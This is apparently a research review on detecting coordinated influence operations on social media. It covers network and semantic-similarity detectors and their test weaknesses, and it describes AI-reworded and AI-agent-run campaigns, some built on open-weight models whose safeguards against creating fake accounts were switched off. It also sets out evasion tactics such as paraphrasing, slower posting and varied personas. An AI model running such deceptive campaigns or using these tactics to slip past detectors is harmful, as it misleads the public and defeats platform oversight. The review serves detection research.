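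A rare hashtag is much stronger evidence. About 6% of the operation's accounts used #unhumanrightscouncil, compared with 0.003% of other accounts. By the same calculation, an account with that hashtag and an empty profile has a 97% chance of belonging to the operation. But a rule requiring both would miss at least 94% of the operation's accounts. The full method has to balance such clues, and it has to estimate all these rates without knowing which accounts belong to the operation.

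The method's results varied a lot. One measure is the area under the precision-recall curve, roughly the average precision as the investigator flags more accounts. The method scored 0.90 on Xinjiang and 0.63 on Hong Kong, but 0.31 on an Iranian operation during the 2020 US presidential debates and 0.13 on a Russian one that joined the Black Lives Matter discussion in 2016. Random flagging would have scored 0.003 or less on all four, so even 0.13 is a big improvement. The published version also reports that the method beat two existing unsupervised methods, which need no labelled examples, on every topic.

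The flags were a poor fit for the two weaker cases. Even a version trained on the correct labels scored only 0.49 on each. That is a worrying sign for detecting current operations, because an AI model can fill in an empty profile in seconds.

### Learning from known operations

Supervised methods learn from already labelled accounts. Luceri and colleagues turned each account's position in their merged network into a list of 128 numbers and trained a classifier on the lists. It averaged an AUC of 0.94 and a precision of 0.96. When they put all six countries' operations into one network, precision was 0.95 and recall was 0.70.

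A graph neural network describes each account partly by the accounts connected to it. It starts with a few numbers for each account, such as how many others the account interacts with, and repeatedly combines them with the numbers for the connected accounts. After two rounds, an account's description also reflects accounts two connections away.

*ALETHEIA* (Saeed, King and Huang, 2025) tested this on a Russian operation that Reddit had exposed. It measured success with F1, which combines precision and recall and is high only if both are high. The network alone gave an F1 of 0.94, and adding numerical summaries of the users' posts raised it to 0.96. One type of text summary, used without the network, had an AUC of 0.51, barely better than guessing.

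These scores are less impressive than they look because the Reddit network consisted of known operation accounts and users who had replied to them or reposted their submissions. Someone searching for an unknown operation has no list of known accounts to start from.

Saeed and colleagues also reported F1 scores of 0.95 or more for operations from five countries on X. But that data included no tweets from ordinary users, who appeared in the network only if an operation account had replied to them, reposted them or mentioned them. Every recorded link therefore started from an operation account, which could have made those accounts much easier to identify. Real platform data would also include ordinary users talking to each other.

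Supervised methods also depend on new operations resembling old ones. *Mapping state-sponsored information operations with multi-view modularity clustering* notes that operators changed their behaviour as detectors improved, for example in how they shared links on Reddit. Minici and colleagues (2025), in *IOHunter*, try to reduce this dependence by combining a graph neural network with a language model. They report better results than existing methods when labels are scarce and when a system trained on one operation is applied to another. Testing across operations is the right approach, although all the operations they used had already been detected.

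### Testing on accounts that platforms caught

Most of the evidence comes from Twitter's archive of removed accounts, which contains more than 140 datasets from 21 countries. Researchers also need data from ordinary accounts to measure how often a detection method flags them by mistake. *Labeled Datasets for Research on Information Operations* (Seckin, Pote and colleagues, 2025) provides this data for 26 campaigns, with over 13 million posts by 303,000 accounts that discussed similar topics at the same time as the campaigns.

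Twitter never fully explained how it identified the removed accounts. If it caught them partly because they reposted the same tweets, then a method that looks for shared reposts will do well on them. If Twitter missed an operation, that operation's accounts count as ordinary in the test, and a method that finds them is wrongly penalized for false alarms.

Another problem is that researchers typically have an operation account's full history but at most 100 posts from each ordinary account used for comparison. The Chinese data that Luceri and colleagues used contains roughly 2,700 tweets per operation account and 46 per ordinary account. An account with 2,700 tweets has far more chances to match another account's activity, whether or not anyone is coordinating them.

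Iannucci, Matakos and Kivelä (2026), in *Statistical Detectability of Coordination*, found signs of both problems in the 26 campaigns. Their crudest models of ordinary behaviour, which ignored daily routines and viral posts, recovered the labelled accounts best. They concluded that these accounts weren't hiding in normal patterns of activity. This may be because the platform never caught the operations that did hide, or because of how researchers collected the comparison accounts.

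Their scores were also much lower than those above. Of 20 earlier methods tested on the same campaigns, the best had a median F1 of 0.39, about what a method with 39% precision and 39% recall would get. Their own method reached 0.62 using reposts but only 0.40 across all the traces, even though they gave it the number of operation accounts to find. Luceri's classifier had an F1 of 0.82, but the studies' set-ups differ too much for a direct comparison. Still, the gap suggests that a single high score is weak evidence of how well a method would do on a new operation.

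Researchers have found some ways to identify these accounts without relying on a platform's list of removed accounts. *Attentional DoS* (2026) describes earlier work that identified repost bots by buying their services on a black market, and other work that looked for accounts that posted in sync and then immediately deleted the posts. Each method covers only one kind of operation.

The archive is also too old to show how well the methods work on operations that use current AI models. The accounts that Luceri and colleagues studied were active no later than 2020, and the X data behind *ALETHEIA* came from releases between 2018 and 2022.

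### Fans, activists and newsrooms

The most serious objection to all these methods is that sincere people act together too. On 22 October 2018, shortly before the US midterm elections, the largest hashtag cluster that Pacheco and colleagues found consisted of 404 accounts using Backfire Trump, an app that tweeted at the president on its users' behalf whenever somebody died from gun violence. One of the smallest clusters was a pair of accounts sharing an animal welfare group's election endorsements. Strangers can also post identical messages when they use the share buttons on news websites.

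Cinus, Luceri and Minici (2024), in *Exposing Cross-Platform Coordinated Inauthentic Activity*, searched posts on X, Telegram and Facebook from May and June 2024, before the US election. They used only shared links to connect accounts on different platforms, because Telegram messages and tweets differ too much in form for their text to be compared reliably. To limit false alarms, they raised their cut-offs until the remaining groups suddenly became dense.

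A further search for similar text within each platform flagged 16 accounts on Facebook, all belonging to The Young Turks, a left-leaning news network.

Cinus and colleagues found that coordinated channels made up about 1% of the Telegram channels they observed but posted almost half of all links to Russian state-affiliated media. None of the coordinated channels had a connection to a media organisation. The researchers saw this as a possible Russian operation, but they had no ground truth to check it against, and people who simply like the same Russian outlets could produce a similar pattern.

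They also ran an AI-text detector on the posts. Coordinated accounts used more AI-generated text than other accounts on Telegram, less on Facebook, and about the same amount on X. So at least in 2024, AI text wasn't a consistent sign of coordination.

Many coordinated accounts have nothing to do with politics. *Crude, Commercial, and Self-Referential* (2026) covers 734,173 coordinated Chinese-language accounts on X, which published 495 million posts in about two years. As the title suggests, much of their activity was commercial. An investigator who treated every coordinated account as part of an influence operation would greatly overestimate how common such operations are.

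### Ruling out coincidence

One way to answer this objection is to estimate how much similarity would arise without coordination. Iannucci and colleagues take two accounts that acted on the same item, such as a link or hashtag, and measure the time between their actions. They then redraw the times at random in 100 trials and count how many produce a gap at least as short as the real one. If few do, coincidence is a poor explanation for the real gap.

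The answer depends on what the redrawing preserves. In the invented town of Port Ellery, two neighbours may post at the same time because both are on their lunch break. A baseline that keeps each account's usual hours allows for this. Hundreds of residents may also share a story within an hour because it has just come out, which calls for a baseline that keeps the story's rise and fall in popularity. Iannucci and colleagues tested both baselines but had none that allowed for both effects at once.

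A mathematical model predicted that an operation would be easy to detect in 84% of the combinations of campaign and trace with the crudest baseline, but in only 36% with the popularity baseline. Some of that drop occurs because many items had only two accounts acting on them, and redrawing the times for those items can't show that anything is unusual.

Their tests also show that a dense cluster is weak evidence of an operation. The search programs found a denser-than-chance group in almost every case, even when it had little to do with the operation. When Iannucci and colleagues pooled all seven traces, the operation's accounts typically made up only 4% to 22% of the group, depending on the baseline, and the rest were mostly ordinary accounts.

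Using a comparison group can also overturn a finding. *Evidence of inter-state coordination amongst state-backed information operations* argued that different governments' operations had worked together. Pantè, Axelrod and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Interaction Patterns*, tested claims of this kind using several traces and a comparison group of ordinary accounts, and found no evidence that states had coordinated.

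### How small a group can be

Small groups are harder to find, and Iannucci and colleagues worked out by how much. They give each pair of accounts a score of −ln(*p*) − 1, where *p* is the chance that two independent accounts would act so close together in time. Independent pairs score 0 on average. For a small group of *k* operation accounts among *n* accounts in total, a fast search needs the group's pairs to have an average score above roughly:

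√*n* / (*k* − 1)

With 101 operation accounts among 10,000, the average must exceed 1, and with 51 it must exceed 2. With 101 among a million, it must exceed 10, which is a good reason to start with one topic instead of a whole platform.

There is also a lower limit, which no method can beat however much computing power it has. For small groups it is about √(2 ln(*n*/*k*) / (*k* − 1)), or 0.3 for 101 accounts among 10,000. Below it, a method's false alarm rate and miss rate must add up to at least 34%. (The model assumes that all pairs are independent and that the operation behaves as one uniform group, so real thresholds will differ.)

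Combining traces helped less in the 26 campaigns than it could in theory, because different accounts took part in different activities and the average pair of accounts had data for only 1.34 of the seven traces. In theory, four equally informative and independent traces halve the score needed from each. Combining traces also brought in dense groups of ordinary users, and the search recovered less of the operation than it did from the best single traces.

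### Timing and human review

Timing can separate some organised groups from ordinary fans. Many people share the same link, but *A General Method to Find Highly Coordinating Communities in Social Media* (2021) cites the argument that they're unlikely to do so repeatedly within a short time unless they coordinate. It describes one study that treated accounts as connected if they had reposted a tweet within ten seconds of its publication.

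Looking for unusually fast reposts works best against software that reposts automatically. Luceri and colleagues found an average AUC of only 0.53 with a ten-second limit and 0.62 with a 60-second limit. A patient operator can avoid detection by this method by adding random delays.

Human review catches obvious mistakes. Anybody who opened the 16 Facebook accounts could see that they belonged to a news network. Pacheco and colleagues recommend inspecting every suspicious cluster, partly because their method doesn't show whether a group is malicious or automated.

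Public posts may not show whether coordinated accounts are authentic. *Optimal and heuristic strategies for evaluating the influence of coordinated behavior* (Di Marco, Cinelli and colleagues, 2026), which studied the 2019 British general election, described accounts only as coordinated because the data couldn't establish whether they were authentic.

Suppose a dockworkers' union opposes the sale of the town's harbour. Every week it emails its members an article, and forty of them post it within ten minutes. A good statistical baseline should flag these accounts, because they are acting together. Forty fake accounts could produce the same pattern. A reviewer who knows the town might recognise some of the dockworkers, but an outsider with only the posts may be unable to tell the two groups apart.

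## Do those methods work when AI rewords every post?

Rewording defeats any method that looks for copied text, and with AI it takes almost no effort. But reworded posts keep their meaning, so if a group of channels pushes one claim several times a day, comparing posts by meaning can pick out the group even when no two posts share a sentence. If each channel pushes the claim only once a day among many ordinary posts, most of the channels flagged this way are false positives. The best evidence for this comes from a single experiment on Telegram data, so the exact numbers may not carry over to other platforms. In a real network on X that reworded its posts, the best clues were the accounts' creation dates, photos and working hours.

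### Planting campaigns among real channels

In an experiment, Antonakaki and Ioannidis added invented channels carrying AI-written campaigns to a dataset of real Telegram messages. They had collected 1.07 million messages in English and Russian from 195 public channels, covering the conflicts between Israel and Gaza and between Israel and Iran from March to August 2025. They posted nothing to Telegram, and every claim in the campaigns was fictional, such as a made-up relief group diverting aid convoys or a vague rumour about a new humanitarian corridor.

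Each invented channel borrowed the voice of a real one. Every day an open-weight model, Qwen2.5-72B, wrote ten ordinary posts for it in response to that day's real headlines, plus one or four posts pushing the campaign's claim. The 20 campaigns lasted two weeks each and varied in several ways:

- **Wording:** the channels copied one text, paraphrased it, split into Russian and English halves, or restated the claim in their own borrowed voices.
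- **Timing:** they posted within five minutes of each other or spread their posts over six hours.
- **Size:** a campaign had five, ten or 20 channels.
- **Links:** the posts carried a shared link or none.
- **Background:** the campaign ran in a calm fortnight in July or during the war between Israel and Iran in June, when ordinary channels posted far more.

The researchers generated each campaign three times, with new text and different borrowed voices, and averaged the results. They ran five detectors on them, mostly versions of the similarity-network method, which differ in what counts as a match between two channels:

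| Detector | What counts as a match |
|---|---|
| Identical text | The same text within an hour |
| Shared links | The same link within an hour |
| Synchrony | Posts in the same two-minute slots, more often than the channels' activity would predict |
| Shared words | A large overlap in words and word pairs within six hours |
| Semantic similarity | Very close meaning within six hours, in either language |

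For the last one, software turns each post into a list of numbers, so that posts with similar meanings get similar lists. The software was trained on several languages, so a post and its translation should also get similar lists.

### What rewording hides

The table gives the AUC of four detectors on some of the ten-channel campaigns. None of these campaigns used links. The channels made four campaign posts a day unless the row lists a different rate.

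| Campaign | Identical text | Synchrony | Shared words | Semantic similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copied, posted together | 1.00 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Paraphrased, posted together | 0.41 | 0.95 | 0.86 | 1.00 |
| Paraphrased, spread out | 0.41 | 0.43 | 0.88 | 1.00 |
| Russian and English, spread out | 0.44 | 0.49 | 0.91 | 1.00 |
| Own voices, spread out, during the war | 0.36 | 0.44 | 0.84 | 1.00 |
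| Paraphrased, spread out, vague claim, one post a day | 0.42 | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.94 |
| Own voices, spread out, vague claim, one post a day | 0.42 | 0.54 | 0.87 | 0.87 |

The identical-text detector was perfect on copied posts but no better than guessing on reworded ones, where its AUC ranged from 0.36 to 0.53. Some scores probably fell below 0.5 because ordinary news channels sometimes publish the same agency line word for word, while the planted channels hardly ever did. The synchrony detector scored 0.95 to 0.97 when the planted channels posted together, whatever the wording, and 0.42 to 0.54 when they didn't. The link detector was perfect when the posts shared a link and useless otherwise.

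Comparing words held up better, because a paraphrase of a story about a made-up relief group still has to name the group. With a vague claim and no distinctive names, the AUC for paraphrases fell to 0.74. With a named claim but only five channels, it was 0.63. (It stayed at 0.92 when channels restated a vague claim in their own voices. That may be partly because the rewriting failed for 3% to 6% of such posts and the original text went out unchanged.)

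Semantic similarity had a rounded AUC of 1.00 on all 18 campaigns with four campaign posts a day. In each, planted channels made up at least 87% of the top places on the list.

The mixed-language result doesn't show that the method can match channels across languages. A channel's score is the sum of its five strongest ties, and in a ten-channel campaign split evenly between Russian and English, every channel has four partners in its own language. Those four ties alone could produce a high score. An earlier study by the same researchers, *Detecting Synthetic Political Narratives in Cross-Platform Social Media Discourse* (2026), found that the Russian channel Rybar had unusually low similarity to English-language channels and attributed this to the language gap.

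*Amplification to Synthesis* (Cho and Yoon, 2026) compared tweets from presidential debate days in 2016 and 2024, but the comparison can't show how far AI has moved real operations from copying to rewording. Word overlap within groups of similar tweets fell from 0.99 to 0.27, where 1 means identical wording. The 2016 tweets came from known Russian troll accounts and included many retweets, which are identical by definition. The 2024 tweets came from a general collection about the election, and one of the groups was about Taylor Swift endorsing Kamala Harris, which thousands of fans would describe in varied wording without AI.

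### Why a quiet campaign is hard to find

The strength of the tie between two channels depends on how much of their output matches:

tie = matching pairs of posts / √(posts by one channel × posts by the other)

Without the division, large news channels came out on top simply because they publish so much about the same events.

By a rough calculation, slowing a campaign down lowers the score. Suppose a planted channel publishes four campaign posts and ten ordinary posts a day, which makes 196 posts in two weeks, 56 of them for the campaign. If each campaign post matches its counterpart on another planted channel and nothing else matches, the tie between the two channels is 56/196, or 0.29, and five such ties give a score of 1.43. With one campaign post a day, the tie is 14/154, or 0.09, and the score is 0.45.

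When Antonakaki and Ioannidis measured 195 ordinary channels over one calm week, the median score was 0.14, and a tenth of the channels, about 20, scored above 0.44. The louder campaign scored far above 0.44, but the quieter one scored right around it. Those 20 or so ordinary channels are more than enough to fill the first ten places on an investigator's list.

In this calculation, a campaign's share of each channel's output matters more than the number of posts. That share is 29% in the louder campaign and 9% in the quieter one.

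This is also why the AUC stayed high on the two quiet campaigns even though the top ten contained at most about one planted channel on average. At an AUC of 0.87, the average planted channel outranks most of the 195 ordinary channels, but about 25 still rank above it.

Reading further down the list catches more planted channels but also flags more ordinary ones. To catch eight of the ten planted channels in the quietest campaign, an investigator would also have to flag 16.6% of the ordinary channels, or about 32. One flag in five would then be right, which is workable for someone who can check 40 channels by hand. But planted channels made up about 5% of this collection. With ten among 10,000 channels and the same error rates, only about one flag in 200 would be right. The researchers could also set the threshold to catch exactly 80% because they knew which channels were planted, and a real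 investigator wouldn't know that.

Combining several weak signs might help. *A null model to detect coordinated online behavior* (2026) describes a method that shuffles the data to estimate how often each similarity would arise by chance, then combines those probabilities for every pair of accounts. Under one standard formula, four independent signs that would each arise by chance 5% of the time have a combined probability of about 0.2%. But 205 channels form 20,910 pairs, so about 49 pairs would look that suspicious by chance, and a ten-channel campaign has only 45 pairs in total. In the quiet Telegram campaigns, the detectors for identical text, links and synchrony were all close to guessing, so they would add little to a combined score.

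### Who gets wrongly flagged

For campaigns with four posts a day, the threshold that caught 80% of planted channels wrongly flagged at most 0.3% of ordinary ones, which is less than one channel. In the quietest campaign, wrong flags were more common and very uneven across types of channel. Semantic similarity flagged 30% of the channels the researchers labelled "alternative geopolitics", 29% of those collecting open-source reports about the war, and 27% of Iran-aligned ones. It flagged 16% of pro-Russian channels, 2% of Palestinian and Arab ones, and no Israeli ones.

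The detector that compared words had a different bias. During the June war, it flagged five of the eight Israeli channels (62.5%) and 8% of the Palestinian and Arab ones. With so few Israeli channels, the exact percentages shouldn't be given much weight, but the reversal suggests that no single correction for political bias would work for every detector.

The most likely explanation is that some communities are more uniform than others. Channels that relay the same news agencies will publish posts with the same meaning. The researchers' earlier study found differences in uniformity on Reddit too. On its measure of average similarity, varied discussion typically scores 0.2 to 0.3, but r/CredibleDefense, a small forum about military affairs, scored 0.51 to 0.62. Its members share a specialist vocabulary, and the researchers saw no coordination behind the score. An analyst who reported that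 Iranian-aligned channels were unusually coordinated might therefore be mistaking shared news sources for coordination. Antonakaki and Ioannidis recommend reporting errors separately for each community, which seems like a minimum for anyone who publishes such findings.

### When ordinary channels also write with AI

The researchers also built a simulated Telegram, in which the same AI model played 100 ordinary channels. Each had a real channel's description, some of that channel's old posts and a feed of recent messages. Real posts from 20 state-affiliated channels supplied the news. The researchers planted campaigns in this simulation too, expecting the test to be harder than the first.

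Every detector failed. Semantic similarity scored AUCs of only 0.57 to 0.61, even on the kind of paraphrased campaign it had detected perfectly in the real data. When set to catch 80% of the planted channels, it also flagged 62 to 72 of the 120 ordinary ones.

The main reason was that the simulated channels were so alike. With no campaign present, their median semantic similarity score was 6.1, about 40 times the 0.14 of their real counterparts. They all used the same model to react to the same news, so their ordinary posts already looked like a coordinated campaign.

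There was a second reason, which makes the result harder to interpret. In the simulation, planted channels published about 45 ordinary posts a day instead of ten, so the campaign's share of their output fell from 29% to 8%. By the rough calculation above, that drop alone would have cut their scores to about 0.4, the level of the quiet campaigns. So the loud campaigns might have been hard to find even against a real background.

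Antonakaki and Ioannidis see the simulation as a warning, because the variety that makes a campaign stand out may shrink as more people write with AI. That is plausible, but a 40-fold change seems unlikely, since real people use different models, ask for different things and have their own opinions. The simulated channels also focused more on the war, which took up 52% of their messages in the main three-month run, compared with 27% for the real channels.

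Comparing posts by meaning can't separate the members of a campaign from the people it has persuaded. This problem appeared in the simulation and could easily occur in real life. In each of two runs with a paraphrased campaign, 15 ordinary channels that had planted channels in their feeds began restating the campaign's claim in their own words. None did when the planted channels had no followers. The detector wrongly flagged 11 of the 15.

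### A reworded network on X

The planted campaigns were simpler than real ones. Their channels had only two weeks of history, whereas real operations often use older accounts. One model wrote all the text, and no human operator adjusted the plan. Most of the headlines on which the ordinary posts were based came from Russian state outlets, which may have made those posts less varied than real ones. A field case is messier, but it shows what investigators can find outside a designed test.

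Alethea's *PromptPasta* (2025) describes at least 400 accounts on X that praised figures in the second Trump administration. The title plays on "copypasta", text that people repeatedly copy and paste, but in this network an AI model apparently reworded each message. Dozens of replies might call the press secretary, Karoline Leavitt, "honest" and "transparent" in slightly different sentences. Alethea's software detected coordination among some of the accounts, mostly from their attributes and posting behaviour, but the rewording made it harder to find the rest of the network.

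Many of the clues had nothing to do with wording:

- Most of the accounts had been opened in batches on the same dates. Alethea notes that this can happen innocently after a major event, but no event fitted these dates.
- Many profile pictures were stolen or came from stock photo sites, and a few accounts shared a picture.
- The accounts posted only replies to people outside the network, often five to 15 minutes after the original post.
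- They were active from about 8am to 8pm US Eastern time and almost silent at weekends.

That last pattern suggests a job or a schedule, since sincere political enthusiasts don't usually take the weekend off.

The text contained clues too. Some accounts used the hashtag #Trump2021 or misspelled Leavitt's first name. One posted what looked like an error message from an AI model, and Alethea got exactly the same message from Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. Alethea treats this match as suggestive but not conclusive. It also asked Gemini whether the message came from a Google model. The answer, "probably", adds little evidence because AI models are unreliable at identifying their own output.

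The strangest clue was a political split within a cluster of about 140 accounts. After the Justice Department announced in July 2025 that it would not release a "client list" from the Jeffrey Epstein case, some of the accounts defended the decision and others attacked it. One account that had praised Attorney General Pam Bondi began alleging a cover-up. Alethea suggests that the AI was following the general mood online instead of a fixed script. Real Trump supporters were divided as well, so the split looks odd only to someone who already suspects that the accounts have one operator.

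The network averaged about 390 posts a day, or roughly one per account. The quietest planted campaigns on Telegram posted at the same rate, but these accounts had far fewer ordinary posts to hide among. Comparing posts by meaning might therefore have grouped many of them together. It would probably also have caught many sincere supporters, since calling a press secretary honest is not a distinctive opinion.

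Alethea didn't identify who ran the network, and nobody has a complete list of its accounts, so the share that Alethea found is unknown. The audience seems to have been small. Darren Linvill of Clemson University told NBC News, in remarks relayed by Futurism, that such accounts are there "to just be occasionally seen" in the replies. The Clemson report *digital yard signs* found that accounts in an earlier network also posted only replies. Those accounts averaged 24 followers, mostly fake, and a typical post got several dozen views.

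### Judging one account at a time

Older bot detectors examine individual accounts, so rewording across a group might affect them less. *BotSim* (Qiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) tested this by retraining 11 existing detection methods on data from 1,000 AI-run accounts in a simulated version of Reddit and 1,907 real Reddit users. GPT-4o mini wrote the bots' posts and chose what they replied to.

A method that used only text was right 50.8% of the time, down from 96.2% on a set of Twitter bots from 2015. Always answering "human" would have been right about 66% of the time. Methods based on numerical account data, such as how often an account posts, were right 71% to 78% of the time. The best method also used data on who replied to whom, and was right 89.9% of the time.

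Part of that success came from the way the researchers built the test. They had collected the real users' activity in advance, so no real user could reply to a bot, and the bots were easy to recognise as accounts that people ignored. When the researchers reversed some of the links to imitate replies from people, accuracy fell at first, but it recovered once they had reversed more than half, because that created a new artificial pattern. *Beyond Individual Mimicry* (Bu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that both text-based and network-based detectors performed substantially worse in a later simulation with more realistic social networks.

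Another idea is to look for accounts that are too consistent. Olejnik (2025), in *AI Propaganda factories with language models*, gave four small AI models eight political personas, such as a sarcastic far-right one and an empathetic moderate. The models wrote 11,520 replies to 180 discussions from a Reddit debating forum. Another copy of one of the models graded how well each reply fitted its persona, from 1 to 5. The median grade was above 4, and the average changed very little when the grader was also shown the surrounding discussion. For a typical persona, the score for political consistency varied by about 6% around its average.

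The choice of persona affected the replies much more than the choice of model. If that holds in real operations, a detector based on an account's persona might keep working after the operator changes models, whereas text classifiers often fail. None of the replies was a refusal, so they would not have contained the kind of slip that led Yang and Menczer to the fox8 botnet.

Olejnik's suggestion is reasonable, but the study didn't test a detector and had no human comparison group. Many real people also argue for the same politics in the same tone for decades. Some PromptPasta accounts were inconsistent, praising the television host Rachel Maddow one month and attacking her another. Until someone measures how consistent ordinary users are, the false positive rate for treating either consistency or contradiction as a warning sign will be unknown.

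### Variety and volume

In the planted Telegram campaigns, ten channels each published four campaign posts a day, or 560 in two weeks, whether they copied the text or paraphrased it. The identical-text detector worked perfectly on the copied posts but was useless on the paraphrased ones, while semantic similarity worked equally well on both.

Campaigns that cut back to one campaign post a day largely escaped detection by semantic similarity, but their total output fell by three quarters, to 140 messages. More accounts could make up the difference, but every account has a creation date, a profile and a schedule, all of which helped expose PromptPasta.

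The experiment tested only two posting rates, and both slower campaigns also used vague claims. It therefore can't show how quickly detection gets worse as posting slows from four posts a day to one, or whether a slow campaign with a distinctive story would be easier to find.

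## What changes when AI agents run the accounts?

AI agents let a small team run many accounts, each with its own voice, memory and schedule, so some of the clues that exposed older networks may disappear. But operators still need accounts and have to push a message through them, which can leave traces over time. The agent-run campaigns found so far were crude. A careful one is less likely to be noticed, so these cases can't show how well agents can hide. Simulated agents leave strong traces of coordination, but their assigned goal was to spread a message, not to avoid detection.

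### The campaigns reported in 2026

The main public evidence is a New York Times report, *Iran and China Create First-of-Their-Kind Autonomous A.I. Influence Campaigns* (Frenkel, Tan and Volz, 2026), which described campaigns from China, Iran and Israel. The operators built agents from Chinese open-weight models, usually after switching off the safeguards against opening fake accounts. US officials said this was one of the first times such agents had handled every stage of a campaign, from creating accounts to coordinating their messages. Investigators may have no AI company logs to check when operators use open-weight models.

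The Iranian campaign, which US investigators judged to be state-backed, used accounts that posed as ordinary Americans in big cities. They tagged journalists and politicians in comments, shared memes and criticised Republicans. Nearly 80,000 people followed the accounts, according to *Iran, China use AI to sway social apps*.

That network may have had very few accounts. Meta's *Adversarial Threat Report* (2026) describes a takedown of what looks like the same campaign. According to the Combat Antisemitism Movement's *Meta Removes Iran-Linked Network That Faked American Personas*, Meta removed four Facebook and 31 Instagram accounts whose invented owners were activists, students and graphic designers in Washington, San Diego and Atlanta. About 79,400 accounts followed at least one of the Instagram accounts, an average of at least 2,500 followers each. If this is the same network, there were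 only 35 accounts to find on Facebook and Instagram, though the operators may have had others on X or TikTok.

One of the two Israeli campaigns came from IntelEye, a Tel Aviv firm founded by former employees of the spyware company NSO Group. Its agents commented on posts about Israel's national elections and published material for and against Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu. A US security official said the agents had created thousands of accounts. IntelEye's co-founder, Maor Sellek, instead said the company had bought 10,000 accounts and given them to agents, but that only about 1,000 worked (The Jerusalem Post, 2026).

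Agents that open accounts in bulk may leave a cluster of creation dates, like the one that helped expose the PromptPasta network. Bought accounts may not show this pattern, because they can come from many sellers who opened them years apart.

Sellek said the work was defensive research into how people could misuse poorly protected models. He also accepted that IntelEye should have told the platforms, according to ChinaTechNews' *AI agents created thousands of fake accounts* (2026). Posting on both sides of an election would fit either a technical test or an attempt to inflame an argument. The accounts were inauthentic in both cases, but whether they amounted to an influence operation depends on IntelEye's aim, which their behaviour doesn't show.

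Little has been published about how investigators found these campaigns. Social media companies and US intelligence became aware of IntelEye's activity earlier in the year, and Meta detected and removed most of the accounts. US intelligence, technology companies and security researchers traced the Chinese and Iranian campaigns to state-backed groups. Officials revealed little about the Chinese campaign except that it used the same basic approach. It's therefore unclear whether investigators found the agents through their behaviour or through more ordinary evidence, such as sign-up data.

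### Careless commenters on Telegram

Graphika's *The “OrdinAIry People” Who Couldn’t Steal Christmas* (2025) describes a simpler case with clearer clues. In late 2024, Graphika found more than 500 Telegram accounts that posted pro-Russian comments in several languages, and the network was still active a year later. Some accounts posed as US citizens living near the southern border or as Arab immigrants. The accounts were probably less autonomous than the agents of 2026. Graphika thinks that fixed prompts on political themes drove their replies, whatever the original post was about.

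On 12 December 2024, a Telegram channel about Latin American immigration shared a video of a Peruvian police officer dressed as the Grinch raiding a drug den. The network posted 28 replies within minutes. They took the stunt seriously, complained about the US government's priorities and in some cases mentioned Ukraine. The same accounts left 45 comments about the Israel-Hamas war and US immigration policy under an advertisement for a skincare product. The research group OpenMinds found accounts in a Moldovan part of the network blaming the country's president for bad weather.

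Some other users complained about bots, and administrators deleted comments and banned accounts. Graphika also found accounts with the same profile pictures, profiles that changed at the same time, similar phrasing, and a few profiles that contained the prompt for generating replies.

Some of these clues will last longer than others. A good current model can recognise that a policeman dressed as the Grinch is a joke, so replies that ignore their context should become rarer. The repeated pictures and simultaneous profile changes came from how the operators managed the accounts, so a better writing model wouldn't remove them. An agent could, if its operator thought to ask for a new picture and a separate update schedule for every account.

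### What a swarm would add

Some researchers expect agents to do far more than post comments. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025), in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, which the journal *Science* published in 2026, define a malicious AI swarm as a set of AI-controlled agents that:

1. keep lasting identities and memories;
2. work towards shared goals while varying their tone and content;
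3. adapt in real time to how people and platforms respond;
4. need very little human oversight;
5. can work across several platforms.

Schroeder and colleagues argue that agents could avoid looking alike by using local slang, realistic portraits and different posting rhythms. A central program might periodically update the overall message while each agent decides how to present it. Agents could also try many versions of a message and repeat the ones that get a response.

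Suppose a swarm of AI agents is promoting the sale of Port Ellery's harbour. One account complains about the cost of repairing the sea wall. Another poses as a mother who hopes the buyer will hire her son, and it remembers what it told a neighbour about him last month. A third posts about football for weeks before mentioning the sale. The accounts have no links or phrases in common and post at different hours. Even comparing the meaning of their posts might not connect them, because a repair bill and a son's job prospects are different subjects.

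Most of this is still a forecast. The campaigns in the Times investigation appear to have had some features of a swarm, but the public evidence for each is uneven:

| Feature of a swarm | Evidence from the 2026 campaigns |
|---|---|
| Lasting identities and memory | The Iranian accounts were active during the first half of the year; no details about memory |
| Shared goals with varied content | Officials said agents coordinated the messages; no details about variation |
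| Adapting in real time | Meta described systems that can adapt content, but gave no details of the campaigns |
| Little human oversight | Officials said agents handled every stage |
| Several platforms | Agents opened accounts on Instagram, Facebook, X and TikTok |

Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms*, concluded that there was no clear evidence that fully autonomous swarms were running influence operations at scale. They distinguish swarms from two simpler setups in which people use AI to write content or manage a network of invented personas from the centre. They also regard swarms that revise their own goals as speculative.

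Partnerships between people and AI are expected to come before full automation. A local organiser would know which grievances matter and how people joke about them, while the AI translated, varied the messages and maintained the personas. This could be harder to detect than full automation, because the organiser could stop the network from posting out-of-place comments, such as remarks about Ukraine under a skincare advertisement.

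The lack of evidence for a sophisticated swarm is only partly reassuring, because quiet AI-run accounts can go unnoticed. University of Zurich researchers showed this in an experiment on Reddit, which they disclosed themselves.

### Ten agents with a candidate to promote

Researchers can use simulations to study AI agents without waiting for a real operation to be detected. In *Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents*, Orlando, Saeedi and colleagues (2025) simulated a small social network of 50 agents, all run by the same Llama model. Ten were operators instructed to promote a political candidate and spread a hashtag. The other 40 had profiles based on real Twitter users from the 2020 US election, half of whom leaned towards the campaign's politics and half against it.

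The researchers varied how much the operators knew. In one version, the operators shared a goal but didn't know who their teammates were. In another, they had a list of teammates. In the most organised version, they also reviewed their results every five rounds and proposed tactics, which a separate agent turned into a common strategy. The researchers ran each version three times, for 50 rounds each time.

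| Average similarity between agents | Shared goal only | Knew teammates | Planned together | Ordinary agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meaning of their original posts | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.61–0.63 |
| Which posts they shared | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.35 | 0.11 |

When AI operators didn't know who their teammates were, 82% of their reposts were still of each other's content. The share rose to 96% when they had a list of teammates, and planning together didn't raise it further (94%). One operator explained that it wanted to repost a message because it "strongly supports my teammate's message". A network can therefore look tightly organised even if its members never exchange a private message, so an investigator who finds no command channel shouldn't conclude that the accounts are independent.

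The operators differed greatly from ordinary agents, but a detector would probably find them less easily than this gap suggests. The operators shared instructions and a hashtag to spread, whereas the ordinary agents included both sides of politics. A harder test would compare the operators only with sincere supporters of the candidate. Operators also made up 20% of the population, far more than on a real platform. Orlando and colleagues measured average differences and didn't test a detector, so they report no precision or recall.

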